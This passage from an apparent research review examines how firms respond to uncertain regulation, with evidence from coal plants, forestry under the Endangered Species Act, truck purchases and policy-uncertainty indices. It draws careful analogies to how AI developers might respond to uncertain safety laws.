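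This figure has changed between versions. Dorsey's January 2017 draft put the cost at $386 million, and the $252 million comes from the April 2017 revision. The published article, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), gives $124 million and reports that plants with a lower chance of regulation cut their pollution by 13 percent less on average.

Even the published figure doesn't show that the owners were wrong to wait, because waiting would have saved money in each of the three states if the court had excused them all. The April calculation also leaves out what owners in Florida and Texas gained by paying for their scrubbers later.

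The lawsuit probably shifted some of the extra pollution from other places or years rather than adding it to the total. The number of permits was fixed, so a permit that a plant in Texas used in 2007 was no longer available to anyone in 2011.

### Estimating what owners believed about the mercury rule

The EPA's 2012 Mercury and Air Toxics Standards (MATS) required coal plants to limit mercury and other toxic emissions by 2015, although many received an extension to 2016. Owners couldn't comply by buying permits, and a unit that missed the standard would have to close. Several states challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014 to hear the case. In 2015 the Court sent the rule back to the EPA for further justification but left it in force.

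Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2024), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, inferred how likely plant owners thought enforcement of the federal Mercury and Air Toxics Standards (MATS) was from what the owners did, because no survey had recorded it. Their data cover 310 coal units owned by independent power producers, which sell power on the market and have no guaranteed return. MATS applied to 217 of the units. The other 93 were in states that had already adopted their own mercury rules. State legislatures had passed some of these rules, and agencies had written others together with the plant owners, so few people doubted that the states would enforce them.

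A simplified version of the owner's choice just before the deadline shows how the method works. Let *P* be the perceived enforcement probability, *V* the value of keeping the unit open, *X* the value of closing it (which may be negative, since closing costs money) and *A* the cost of the controls. The owner can do one of three things:

- Carry on without controls, which is worth *PX* + (1 − *P*)*V*, because the unit must close if the rule is enforced.
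- Install the controls, which is worth *V* − *A*.
- Close now, which is worth *X*.

The costs of closing a unit and installing controls also vary from year to year, for instance because the unit is already shut for maintenance. An owner closes a unit now if the cost is below its usual level by more than (1 − *P*)(*V* − *X*). If *V* − *X* is 100, that threshold is 57 when *P* is 43 percent and zero when *P* is 100 percent. An owner installs controls if the cost is below its usual level by more than *A* − *P*(*V* − *X*). Both thresholds fall as *P* rises, so owners who expect enforcement should close units and install controls more often.

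Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculated each unit's profits from hourly data on fuel, output and electricity prices. A wave of closures could mean that owners expected enforcement or that closing was cheap. The units under state rules helped to distinguish these explanations. Their owners were presumably certain of enforcement, so their decisions showed how readily owners close units or install controls when *P* is 100 percent. The researchers then searched for the yearly values of *P* that best explained what owners did under MATS, allowing controls to cost more there because the federal rule was stricter.

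| Year | Units closed under MATS | Units fitted with controls | Estimated perceived enforcement probability | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23 | 2 | 100% | 8 |
| 2013 | 18 | 1 | 74% | 15 |
| 2014 | 7 | 2 | 43% | 18 |
| 2015 | 21 | 9 | 100% | 7 |

The estimates follow the number of units that owners closed or fitted with controls, which fell from 25 in 2012 to 9 in 2014 and then rose to 30. Citing the 43 percent as the proven cause of the low 2014 count would be circular, because the researchers derived it partly from that count. Some outside evidence supports the high estimate for 2012. At the start of that year, owners newly reported plans to retire 8.6 percent of the units subject to MATS, compared with 1.4 percent of units under state rules. For 2014, the researchers point to the Supreme Court's decision to take the case, but the Court announced it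 only in late November, so it can't explain much of what owners did earlier that year.

The standard errors are also large. The 2014 estimate is compatible with values from about 8 to 78 percent, which puts it clearly below 100 percent, but the 2013 estimate is not clearly below that level. Assuming that controls cost the same under state and federal rules lowers the estimates to 62 percent for 2013 and 30 percent for 2014. The researchers advise caution about 2012 because owners under state rules may have had doubts in the year their rule was announced.

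The model also assumes that owners expect to learn nothing more about enforcement before their last chance to act. But an owner in 2014 could hope for a ruling within a year or so, which was a reason to wait even for someone who thought enforcement quite likely. In the model, waiting would count as evidence that the owner thought enforcement unlikely. Owners in 2014 may therefore have put the probability of enforcement higher than the estimated 43 percent.

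Cheap natural gas further complicates the comparison. Most of the state deadlines came before gas prices had fallen as far, when coal plants earned more. In the four years before their deadlines, owners under state rules fitted controls to 30 units and closed 5, whereas owners under MATS fitted controls to 14 and closed 69. The model accounts for gas prices through their effect on profits. But if 2014 was a good year to keep a coal unit open for some reason not reflected in the profit figures, the model would overestimate owners' doubt about the rule.

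### Settling the matter in 2012

The researchers then used the model to simulate an earlier decision. In both versions of the simulation, MATS has a 79 percent chance of enforcement, the average of the four yearly estimates. In one version, owners learn in 2016 whether the rule will apply that year. In the other, they learn in 2012. The expected strictness of the rule is the same, so any difference between the versions comes from how long the uncertainty lasts. Dorsey's comparison does not hold expected strictness constant, though it uses observed behaviour rather than a model.

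| Simulated result, 2012 to 2041 | Outcome known in 2016 | Outcome known in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | $65.96 billion | $67.35 billion |
| Spending on controls | $11.28 billion | $10.62 billion |
| Cost of closing units | $30.27 billion | $29.59 billion |
| Units still open in 2016 | 127.2 | 131.4 |
| Units fitted with controls | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 794 million pounds | 846 million pounds |

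Early certainty raises profits by $1.39 billion, because owners spend less on controls and closures that the rule doesn't require. It also raises pollution, partly because more units stay open. The extra sulphur dioxide causes an estimated $652 million to $1.776 billion in damage. The profit gain falls within that range, so the simulation doesn't show whether the public as a whole would have been better off.

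These numbers match those in the published article, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025), but they depend on the model's details. An earlier draft, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2023), put the gain in profits at $930 million and the extra damage at $809 million to $2.206 billion. The 43 percent estimate for 2014 barely changed between versions.

An example adapted from the paper shows why uncertainty made owners close more units. An owner must decide once whether to close a unit that would otherwise earn *v* million dollars. There is an 80 percent chance that the rule will be enforced, in which case staying open requires controls that cost $200 million.

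An owner who must decide before the court rules expects to pay $160 million for controls, and so closes any unit that would earn less than that. An owner who hears the ruling first closes a unit only if the court upholds the rule and the unit would earn less than $200 million. Hearing the ruling first cuts the chance of closure from 100 to 80 percent for a unit that would earn $100 million, but raises it from zero to 80 percent for one that would earn $180 million.

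If units were spread evenly between 0 and 200, these effects would cancel exactly. Early certainty reduces closures overall only if enough units are bunched near the bottom of that range, where cheap gas had put many coal units by 2012. If the units had been more profitable, early certainty would have increased closures. This is consistent with Gowrisankaran and colleagues' finding that early certainty would have reduced pollution if closure had been unlikely.

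### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the findings rest on different comparisons. Dorsey finds that plants with a lower chance of being regulated took less precaution than plants with a higher chance. Similarly, owners under MATS closed fewer units and installed few controls in the year when enforcement apparently seemed least likely. Gowrisankaran and colleagues find that uncertainty reduces pollution only when they hold the chance of enforcement fixed and change the date at which owners learn the outcome.

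Waiting was also riskier under MATS than under CAIR. Under CAIR, a plant without a scrubber could stay open after 2010 by buying permits or cleaner coal, so an owner who guessed wrong lost some money for a year or two. Under MATS, a unit without controls had to close. Because they had no cheap way to wait, some owners retired units they would have kept if they had known the rule would fail.

### From coal plants to AI developers

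Like the Texas plants that sold on the open market, frontier AI developers have no regulator that lets them charge customers for a safety programme the law turns out not to require. If the coal evidence applies to AI, a lawsuit or federal bill that made a state AI law less likely to survive would lead some developers to put off precautions they take only because of that law. They might also prefer precautions they can easily stop, such as hiring outside evaluators for a single model instead of building a permanent testing team. Similarly, a one-year coal contract is easier to reverse than a scrubber.

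Uncertainty about MATS reduced pollution because owners closed units that were barely worth keeping. That benefit probably doesn't carry over to the largest AI developers, which are nowhere near closing because of fines as small as California's. The relevant case for them is one where closure is unlikely and delay works against the rule's purpose. A small developer, however, might stop training frontier models rather than build a testing programme for a law that might never apply. That would remove a source of risk, along with a competitor.

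Withholding an AI model from one region, as Meta has done in Europe, is a poor equivalent of closing a coal unit because the developer can release the model there later. The researchers estimate that closing a unit cost its owner $327 million, and they model the decision as final.

AI has no equivalent of pollution permits. Under CAIR, an owner who put off installing a scrubber still paid for every ton emitted, and because the supply of permits was fixed, extra pollution in one place meant less was allowed elsewhere. A developer that skips a safety test doesn't have to pay another developer to run an additional one, so delay in AI could add more to total risk than the same delay added to total pollution.

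Delay also does more harm where products change quickly. Uncertainty about CAIR lasted about three and a half years. In that time, an AI developer that put off tests could release several models without them.

Both pollution rules specified what owners had to achieve. The studies are therefore more relevant to laws that may not stay in force, such as a state AI law under threat of preemption, than to laws whose requirements are unclear, such as the EU's duty to carry out an adequate evaluation.

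Researchers would struggle to use the same method to estimate how likely AI developers think enforcement is. Gowrisankaran and colleagues had hundreds of units, detailed data on profits and a comparison group that could be confident about its rules. Only about a dozen frontier developers have published safety frameworks, and the same laws cover many of them. Developers also don't publish what their precautions cost.

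A coal unit is subject to its state's rules, while an AI developer can test a model once and release it in many countries. A settled testing requirement in one large market could therefore keep a developer testing even while laws elsewhere were uncertain, unless the developer chose not to release there.

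## Firms that acted before a rule reached them: early logging and early emission cuts

Coal-plant owners could gain by waiting because they could still install a scrubber later, but a forest owner who waits may lose the right to cut the trees. In North Carolina in the 1980s, some owners appear to have logged early to keep an endangered woodpecker from settling on their land and bringing land-use limits. A decade later, owners of some of the dirtiest American power plants expected lawsuits and reduced their emissions before any were filed.

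### Cutting the pines before the woodpecker came

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a listed animal, and harm includes damaging its habitat. The restriction applies only where the animal lives. A landowner whose pines would suit the red-cockaded woodpecker can legally fell every tree if no woodpeckers live there. Once a colony moved in, federal guidelines from 1985 required the owner to protect 60 to 300 acres for it. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner could keep it away by cutting the trees before they reached that age.

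Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out the owner's choice in a short model. Let *V* be the value of the timber at the best age for cutting, *A* the value of the land under restrictions, *C* the cost of cutting too soon, and *p* the chance that woodpeckers arrive and officials find them. Cutting now is worth *V* − *C*, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*V* + *pA* on average. The owner cuts now if

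*p*(*V* − *A*) > *C*.

If *V* is 100, *A* is 20 and *C* is 10, the owner cuts early whenever *p* exceeds 12.5 percent. A small chance of regulation is enough, because the owner would lose much more from the restrictions than from selling young timber.

To test this, Lueck and Michael used Forest Service surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots in eastern North Carolina. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners had harvested 385 of them by the second visit. Nobody had recorded how likely each owner thought regulation was, so the researchers counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. The birds can travel about 15 miles to find a new home. The comparison controlled for the age and value of the timber, the pine species, the site's productivity and the type of owner.

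A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of being harvested during the period. The chance was 50.9 percent for a stand with 171 colonies within that distance, the average in the part of the state where the birds were most common. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees earlier, by an average of 2.5 years when colonies were counted within 10 miles and 3.3 years when they were counted within 15. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes. If 10 percent of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, made a similar change, shortening his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

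The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The 5-mile count had no clear effect, perhaps because restrictions already kept some owners of the nearest plots from cutting. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and both harvest-age results would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided test. Colonies were densest in the Sandhills region, so some other local difference, such as the distance to a sawmill, might explain part of the gap. On the other hand, woodpeckers live where owners have let pines grow old, which should bias the results toward later harvests near colonies, the opposite of what the study found.

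Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, separately found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were also more likely to cut timber, and to clear whole stands when they did. According to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began felling mature pines after federal officials said they were mapping the bird's habitat.

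Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable pine forest from 1984 to 1990, enough to support 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in ideal conditions. They couldn't tell whether the Endangered Species Act destroyed more habitat than it saved, because it also stopped owners whose land already had woodpeckers from cutting.

Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s, so the pattern seems to have faded. By then the government had roughly halved the acreage it required for each colony. From 1995 it also offered "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which an owner protected an agreed number of birds and faced no further restrictions if more arrived. The agreements removed much of the uncertainty but also made the rule milder, so it's unclear whether early cutting declined because of the lower uncertainty or the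 milder rule.

### Cleaner coal before the lawsuits

The Clean Air Act set strict emission limits for new power plants but exempted most old ones. An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance didn't count as a modification, but the line between the two was unclear. This part of the law, called New Source Review, required owners to report major changes to regulators, but the EPA rarely enforced it.

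In July 1998 the EPA signalled that it would be stricter. In October the trade press reported that it was asking boiler manufacturers for decades of records of work on coal plants. The agency began suing in November 1999 and had named 46 plants by the end of 2000. An owner who lost might have to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on pollution controls or close the plant. Owners didn't know which plants the EPA would target until it sued.

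*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) used the records of 249 old coal plants up to 1997, and the lawsuits the EPA later filed, to estimate each plant's risk of being sued. Plants with large past increases in emissions were more likely to be sued, as were older plants, plants with heavy investment and plants belonging to large companies. The predictions were far from certain, since a risk cutoff low enough to include 90 percent of the plants the EPA sued also included 49 that it didn't.

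The researchers then followed monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at about 105 of the oldest and dirtiest plants. Their model compares each plant with its own earlier emissions, after removing changes common to all plants and allowing for how much electricity each one produced. For a plant with an estimated chance *p* of a lawsuit, emissions between October 1998 and any suit changed by a factor of

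*e*^(−0.40*p*).

A risk of being sued that was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a cut in emissions of roughly 10 percent. This implies a cut of about 33 percent for a plant almost certain to be sued, and less than 3 percent for the median plant, which had a 7 percent chance. After the EPA sued, emissions at the plants it named were about 18 percent below their level before October 1998.

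Owners did this partly by switching to lower-sulphur coal, a change they could reverse if the threat passed. As under CAIR, the permits they saved could cover emissions elsewhere, so total pollution may have fallen by less than these figures indicate.

When the researchers reran the analysis as if the threat had begun in 1997, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that the plants most at risk of a suit were getting cleaner anyway. However, the data run through 2000, when the next phase of the sulphur permit programme began. If that phase put more pressure on those plants than on others, the estimate may include some of its effect.

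Keohane and colleagues conclude that the cuts helped plants avoid lawsuits, because plants whose emissions rose in the year before the suits were more likely to be sued. This is the least secure part of the study, since a direct comparison shows no relationship. The effect appears only when the researchers isolate emission changes driven by each state's demand for electricity, and demand predicts those changes only weakly. The suits also cited old modifications, which no cut in 1999 could undo. Owners may still have believed that a cleaner plant was less likely to be sued, and that belief alone would explain the cuts.

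The study doesn't settle whether owners responded to the chance of a suit or to their uncertainty about it. For most plants the two rose together, because the chance was below 50 percent. If owners responded only to uncertainty, the cuts would be proportional to the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). The researchers tried a version of the model that allows for such a curve, and it gave an effect on the logarithm of emissions of

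−0.52*p* + 0.34*p*².

The second coefficient would be 0.52, equal and opposite to the first, if owners responded only to uncertainty, and zero if their response changed steadily with the chance of a suit. The estimate has a standard error of 0.27, so it is compatible with both. The curve could also mean that owners who felt sure of a lawsuit saw little point in trying to avoid one.

### Trucks bought ahead of a known date

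Firms can act before a rule takes effect even when they are sure what it will require. In 2001 the EPA finalised strict limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy truck engines, to begin with the 2007 model year. Buyers had years of notice about what the rule required and when it would start. The rule didn't apply to trucks already on the road, so a company that bought early could avoid the more expensive engine for as long as it kept the truck.

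Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimate that buyers bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standard took effect, and that sales then fell by about the same number. They estimate that the extra trucks would cause up to $118 million in environmental damage over their lifetimes. The working paper (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) reports that sales were about 4,450 trucks higher than expected in each of the seven months before July 2007 and about 5,200 lower in each of the seven months after.

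These numbers are less reliable than they look because the study had no suitable comparison group and oil prices rose by 66 percent during 2007. The study also compared each month mainly with its calendar-year average, so high sales early in 2007 automatically make the later months look low. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007), a trade report from that March, describes the early buying as having already happened in 2006 and cites analysts' estimates of around 55,000 trucks.

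The researchers saw no similar surge before the standards of 1998, 2002 or 2010, but Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before an earlier deadline. The consultancy ERM (2022) found no effect on employment at truck manufacturers around four such rules, including the one in 2007, but manufacturers might have handled a short surge without hiring. It is fairly certain that many buyers bought trucks early in 2006 and 2007, but the number who did is much less clear.

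Buyers could be confident about the rule but were uncertain about the new engines. The EPA expected the engines to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while industry forecasts ran from $7,000 to $10,000, and nobody knew how reliable the engines would be. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that these doubts strengthened the rush to buy the older ones.

The next large truck rule was much less certain. It lowers the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.20 to 0.035 grams per horsepower-hour from the 2027 model year. Many in the industry expected heavy early buying in 2025. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that it had not arrived, partly because fleets were waiting to see whether the Trump administration would drop the rule. The EPA then said it would revise the rule but keep the 2027 start, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Hard NOx news*. In January 2026, *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy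 in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that some fleets were considering a small round of early purchases. By June, orders for the year were up 125 percent on 2025. Tariffs and trade rules were also changing, so the figures don't isolate the cause, but they fit the idea that uncertainty delayed both compliance and the early buying meant to avoid it.

### Anticipation and uncertainty

A firm anticipates a rule when it acts now because the rule may apply later, however sure the firm is that it will. Uncertainty has a separate effect only if the firm would have acted differently had it known what was coming. By that test, the truck buyers of 2007 were mostly anticipating. The forest owners were also responding to uncertainty, as the earlier illustration shows.

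Suppose that 100 owners each face a 25 percent chance of restrictions. That is above the 12.5 percent threshold, so all 100 cut early. If they knew in advance where the woodpeckers would settle, only the 25 owners who would be restricted would cut early. Uncertainty therefore leads 75 owners to cut stands that the rule would never have covered. At a 10 percent chance, uncertainty instead reduces early cutting, because 10 owners would cut with advance knowledge and none do without it. The expected number of restricted owners is the same with and without advance knowledge, so the difference comes from uncertainty alone. Lueck and Michael can't show this difference with their data, because they compare owners with a higher chance of regulation to owners with a lower one.

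### Escaping the rule or escaping notice

Whether a firm takes more care or less before a rule arrives depends largely on what it can still change. A forest owner could cut the old pines that would have brought the restrictions, and a truck buyer could buy an exempt engine. The coal-plant owners couldn't undo modifications they had made in the 1980s. They could only try to make the EPA less likely to sue them, and the easiest way to do that was to pollute less.

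The same law can encourage both responses. Keohane and colleagues note that the exemption for old plants had led utilities to keep them running longer. They also cite research by Bushnell and Wolfram, which found some evidence that the crackdown discouraged investment in old plants because an upgrade might count as a modification.

AI laws leave developers some ways to avoid their requirements. A grace period for models already on the market, such as the EU's, resembles the exemption for existing trucks and gives developers a reason to release a model before the deadline, perhaps with less testing. A developer could also train a model with too little computing power to fall under California's SB 53. Staying below the threshold isn't necessarily harmful. Unlike the forest owners, who destroyed what the law protected, a developer that trains a smaller model may have made a less dangerous one.

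SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework is closer to the woodpecker case. The law can hold a developer only to what its framework promises, so a detailed promise exposes it to more risk of penalties than a vague one. A developer worried about enforcement could reduce that risk by promising less, much as a landowner could by logging before the trees were old enough for the woodpeckers.

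Lawsuits under general doctrines, like the one California brought against OpenAI, work more like the EPA's campaign. A prosecutor chooses whom to sue, so a developer can't escape by adjusting a date or a computing total, but it has a reason to appear more careful than its rivals. Coal plants had to cut their emissions to appear cleaner, because monitors recorded those emissions every hour. Prosecutors have no such record of an AI developer's testing, so the same pressure could lead developers to write longer system cards without running more tests.

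## Policy uncertainty indices and what they show about corporate fraud

The pollution and forestry studies each deal with one rule or programme. Other researchers measure uncertainty about government policy in general by counting newspaper articles, then check whether companies break the law more often when the count is high. Two studies of Chinese listed companies conclude that they do. Their evidence is weak, and it concerns fraud, which was illegal throughout, so the uncertainty was about other policies.

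### Counting articles

The usual measure is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built the American version from ten large newspapers, starting in January 1985. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three sets:

- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

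Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count.

Some newspapers print more articles than others, and some use these words more freely. Let *X* be the share of a newspaper's articles in a given month that match. Baker and colleagues divide *X* by σ, the standard deviation of that newspaper's share from 1985 to 2009. They average the results across the ten newspapers to get a monthly figure, *Z*, and then rescale it:

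EPU = 100 × *Z* / *M*

where *M* is the average of *Z* from 1985 to 2009.

Suppose there were only two newspapers. In one, 1 percent of this month's articles match and the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, which gives 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. In the other, 0.5 percent match and the standard deviation is 0.25 percentage points, which gives 2.0. The average is 2.25. If *M* is 1.5, the index is 2.25 / 1.5 × 100 = 150, or 50 percent above its average for 1985 to 2009.

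To check the method, students at the University of Chicago read 12,000 articles and judged whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index based on their judgments correlated at 0.86 with the computer-generated index, using quarterly figures for 1985 to 2012. Political drama alone doesn't raise the index much. The government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but under 2 percent mentioned uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

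The index covers much more than regulatory uncertainty. It includes doubt about who will make policy, what they will do and when, and how their decisions will affect the economy. Baker and colleagues therefore also publish narrower indices, which count an article only if it also contains a term specific to the policy area, such as "hospital" or "health insurance" for health care. An index for regulation works the same way.

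Limiting a policy uncertainty index to a narrower topic doesn't separate uncertainty from expected strictness. An article about whether Congress will pass a safety law adds one to the count, and so does an article about whether Congress will repeal such a law. The index can therefore rise whether companies expect stricter rules, weaker rules or, on average, no change.

### What a better classifier changes

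Keywords miss many relevant articles. In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) trained language models on the Chicago students' judgments and tested them on articles not used in training. The keyword rule found 45 percent of the articles the students had flagged, while the best language model found 82 percent. Models that read only the headlines did about as well overall as the keyword rule with the full text.

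The keyword index tends to be high in months when stock returns are low, but Hartley's improved versions don't show this pattern, so the improvement does more than reduce noise. A language model gives each article a probability of being about policy uncertainty, and the researcher chooses the cutoff for inclusion. A lower cutoff adds more articles about war and international tension. Hartley found that the link with stock returns depends on these borderline articles and is concentrated in negatively framed coverage.

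An estimate based on such an index is roughly a weighted average of the effects associated with each kind of coverage. Suppose tariff news is associated with a rise of 2 in some outcome, and war news with a fall of 1. Two researchers using the same newspapers could then get opposite results. One whose index was split equally between the two topics would find a rise of 0.5, while one whose index was 20 percent tariff news and 80 percent war news would find a fall of 0.4.

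### Fraud among Chinese listed companies

The Chinese EPU index applies the keyword method to one newspaper, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. *Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2023), by four researchers at Chinese universities, compares the index's yearly average with fraud records for companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2022. The sample has 33,943 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 5,740 cases of detected fraud. Its definition of fraud includes false records, late disclosure, insider trading and six other types of violation.

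The main model is

chance of detected fraud = γ × *EPU* + company characteristics + industry effect + province effect

with the index and the company characteristics taken from the year before. The researchers estimate γ at 0.185, significant at the 1 percent level. How large an effect that is depends on the scale of the index in the regression, so comparisons between groups of companies are more informative than the number itself.

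| Group of companies | Coefficient on the index |
|---|---|
| Low return on assets | 0.282 |
| High return on assets | 0.088 |
| High debt | 0.230 |
| Low debt | 0.134 |
| Not state-owned | 0.200 |
| State-owned | 0.158 |

The association between policy uncertainty and corporate fraud is strongest among companies with low profits or heavy debts. The researchers argue that changing policies make earnings harder to predict, so more managers miss their targets and falsify the accounts. They add that investors and regulators find false figures harder to spot when every company's results are erratic.

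Ning and Qi (2023), in *Is economic policy uncertainty an excuse for corporate fraud?*, used monthly data on 14,642 fraud records from January 2000 to June 2022. They tracked the number of frauds and their severity, which they based on the punishment for each type of fraud. They then tested for Granger causality, that is, whether past values of one series help predict another.

Over the whole period, Ning and Qi found that the policy uncertainty index didn't predict the number or severity of frauds, and that neither of those predicted the index. The *p*-values ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ning and Qi consider this test unreliable because the relationships in their data changed over time. They repeated it for every 24-month window, found effects in some windows that were significant at the 10 percent level, and concluded that uncertainty and fraud each increase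 the other.

At a 10 percent significance threshold, about one window in ten would show an effect by chance if none existed. The 270 months of data contain 247 windows. The months with a reported effect add up to the following totals.

| Effect tested | Months with a reported effect | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Index on number of frauds | 24 | 10% |
| Index on severity of fraud | 31 | 13% |
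| Number of frauds on index | 15 | 6% |
| Severity of fraud on index | 13 | 5% |

That makes 83 out of 988 tests, or about 8 percent, which is roughly as many as chance alone could produce. The results cluster in runs of several months, as real episodes would, but chance results would also cluster because neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months.

In one window, from November 2008 to July 2009, higher uncertainty was associated with less severe fraud. Ning and Qi attribute this to the Chinese government's stimulus programme, which they think gave companies confidence because its aims were consistent even as individual policies kept changing. They may be right, but a test with this many windows would probably produce some results in each direction anyway.

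### One number for every company

The 33,943 observations in *Economic Policy Uncertainty* contain much less information about uncertainty than their number suggests. The index has one value a year for the whole country, so the study compares at most 16 different values. Companies also share each year's interest rates, stock market and enforcement campaigns. If two companies in the same year have outcomes with a correlation of ρ, then treating *n* companies a year as independent understates the standard error by a factor of about

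√(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is about 2,121. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the true standard error is 4.7 times the naive one, so an apparently strong result could be due to chance.

The study can't remove these shared influences with a year effect, as Dorsey did for coal plants, because the year effect would absorb the index as well. Any other national trend could explain the result. Ning and Qi cite growth in recorded fraud from 117 cases in 2010 to 1,488 in 2020. They also found that the index and both fraud series drift over time instead of returning to a stable average. Series that drift can look closely related even when they are unrelated.

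The four researchers tried replacing the index with its value from a year earlier, with a high-or-low version, and with the American index. None of these solves the problem, because each still gives every company the same number.

A recession could produce the same pattern. Companies' earnings fall, which tempts some managers to falsify them, while the government tries new policies and newspapers write about the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues warn that policy responds to economic conditions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Their own test on American companies uses a better design:

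outcome = company effect + period effect + β × (exposure × *EPU*) + other controls + error

Exposure is the share of a company's revenue from sales to the government. The period effect can stay in this model because the combined term differs between companies. β therefore measures whether a rise in the index affects a defence contractor more than, say, a restaurant chain. Baker and colleagues found that more exposed companies cut investment and slowed hiring when the index rose. The result held when they accounted for companies' different responses to general stock-market uncertainty.

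Neither Chinese study does this for fraud. The comparison of high-debt and low-debt companies comes closest, but high-debt companies also suffer more in a recession. The coal-plant studies have a stronger design because they compare plants that faced different legal risks at the same time.

State-level indices would let a researcher compare companies in different states in the same month. Elkamhi, Jo and Salerno built one for each American state from 204 million newspaper articles in *Measuring “State-Level” Economic Policy Uncertainty*.

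In *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Environmental Inequality*, Luo and Takeuchi used differences between Chinese provinces to study air pollution from 2000 to 2015. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in the policy uncertainty index increased sulphur dioxide exposure among people with less education by about 1.15 micrograms per cubic metre. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, they used only the changes in the index that world import demand could predict. But world demand could also affect pollution directly, because a factory with more export orders burns more coal. The study also doesn't show whether factories broke any rules, since they can pollute more without exceeding their limits.

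Some evidence points the other way. *Economic Policy Uncertainty* cites work by Alandejani and Al-Shaer on companies in the United States, China and the United Kingdom from 2013 to 2020. They found that companies were more likely to take up environmental and social initiatives, such as setting targets for cutting emissions, in times of economic uncertainty. Setting a target is easier than cutting emissions, so the companies may have acted partly for appearances.

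### Recorded fraud and actual fraud

Researchers can count only the fraud that someone detects. If 20 percent of companies commit fraud and regulators catch 40 percent of them, the recorded fraud rate is 8 percent. If regulators start catching 60 percent, the recorded rate rises to 12 percent, even though no company has changed its behaviour.

Detection seems to vary with the economy. In *Financial Regulatory Actions over the Cycle*, Berenberg-Gossler and Pina collected 9,750 regulatory actions against misconduct in the American financial industry from 1990 to 2019 and found fewer after booms and more after busts. Some of the increase after busts may reflect real misconduct in hard times, but clients who have just lost money also have more reason to complain. In Ning and Qi's full-period test of Chinese companies, policy uncertainty predicted neither the number nor the severity of recorded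 frauds. Attention from stock analysts predicted both, perhaps because more scrutiny exposed more fraud.

Fraud records could also understate any increase in actual fraud if policy uncertainty makes false accounts harder to spot, as the four researchers argue it does.

Records of individual financial advisers let researchers follow the same people through good and bad times. Law and Zuo (2020), in *How Does the Economy Shape the Financial Advisory Profession?*, found that advisers who began their careers in a recession were less likely to commit misconduct later, even compared with colleagues at the same firm and location. So a downturn can raise recorded misconduct in the short run and still leave the profession with more honest people. *Individual ethics and economic policy uncertainty* (2026) examines how advisers' misconduct relates to policy uncertainty and considers temporal discounting,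 the tendency to give less weight to later rewards and penalties.

Even if better data confirmed the Chinese result, it would be weak evidence of how companies respond to an unsettled rule. Falsifying accounts was illegal in China throughout the period, and the EPU index mostly reflects doubt about other things, such as taxes, trade and interest rates. The most plausible explanation is financial pressure, which fits the stronger association among unprofitable and indebted companies. An AI developer that is short of money might likewise cut its safety testing, even if it knew exactly what the law required.

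### Measuring uncertainty about AI

The *AI Uncertainty Index* from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, adapts the EPU method to AI. It counts articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together in major news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom and some other European countries. It is meant to capture uncertainty about AI's economic effects, so an article about whether AI will replace accountants could count even if it never mentions a law.

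*The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) finds that the index has little correlation with established measures of economic uncertainty. The study also separates news about AI's expected effects from news about how uncertain those effects are. An unexpected rise in AI uncertainty lowers share prices, hours worked and wages, and has smaller, briefer effects on employment and output.

Nobody appears to have compared this index with developers' safety practices, and the comparison would be hard to interpret. The index rises sharply around notable AI developments. A competitor's new model, for example, could both raise the index and push a developer to shorten its testing, even if no law had become more or less certain.

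### An index of uncertainty about AI rules

An index suited to AI developers would have to track expected strictness and uncertainty separately. Suppose that forecasters estimate each month the chance *p* that a particular law will be in force and enforced, and that *w* is what the law would cost a given developer. The developer's expected burden is the sum over all the relevant laws of

*wp*

and, if the fate of each law is independent of the others, its uncertainty is the sum of

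*w*²*p*(1 − *p*).

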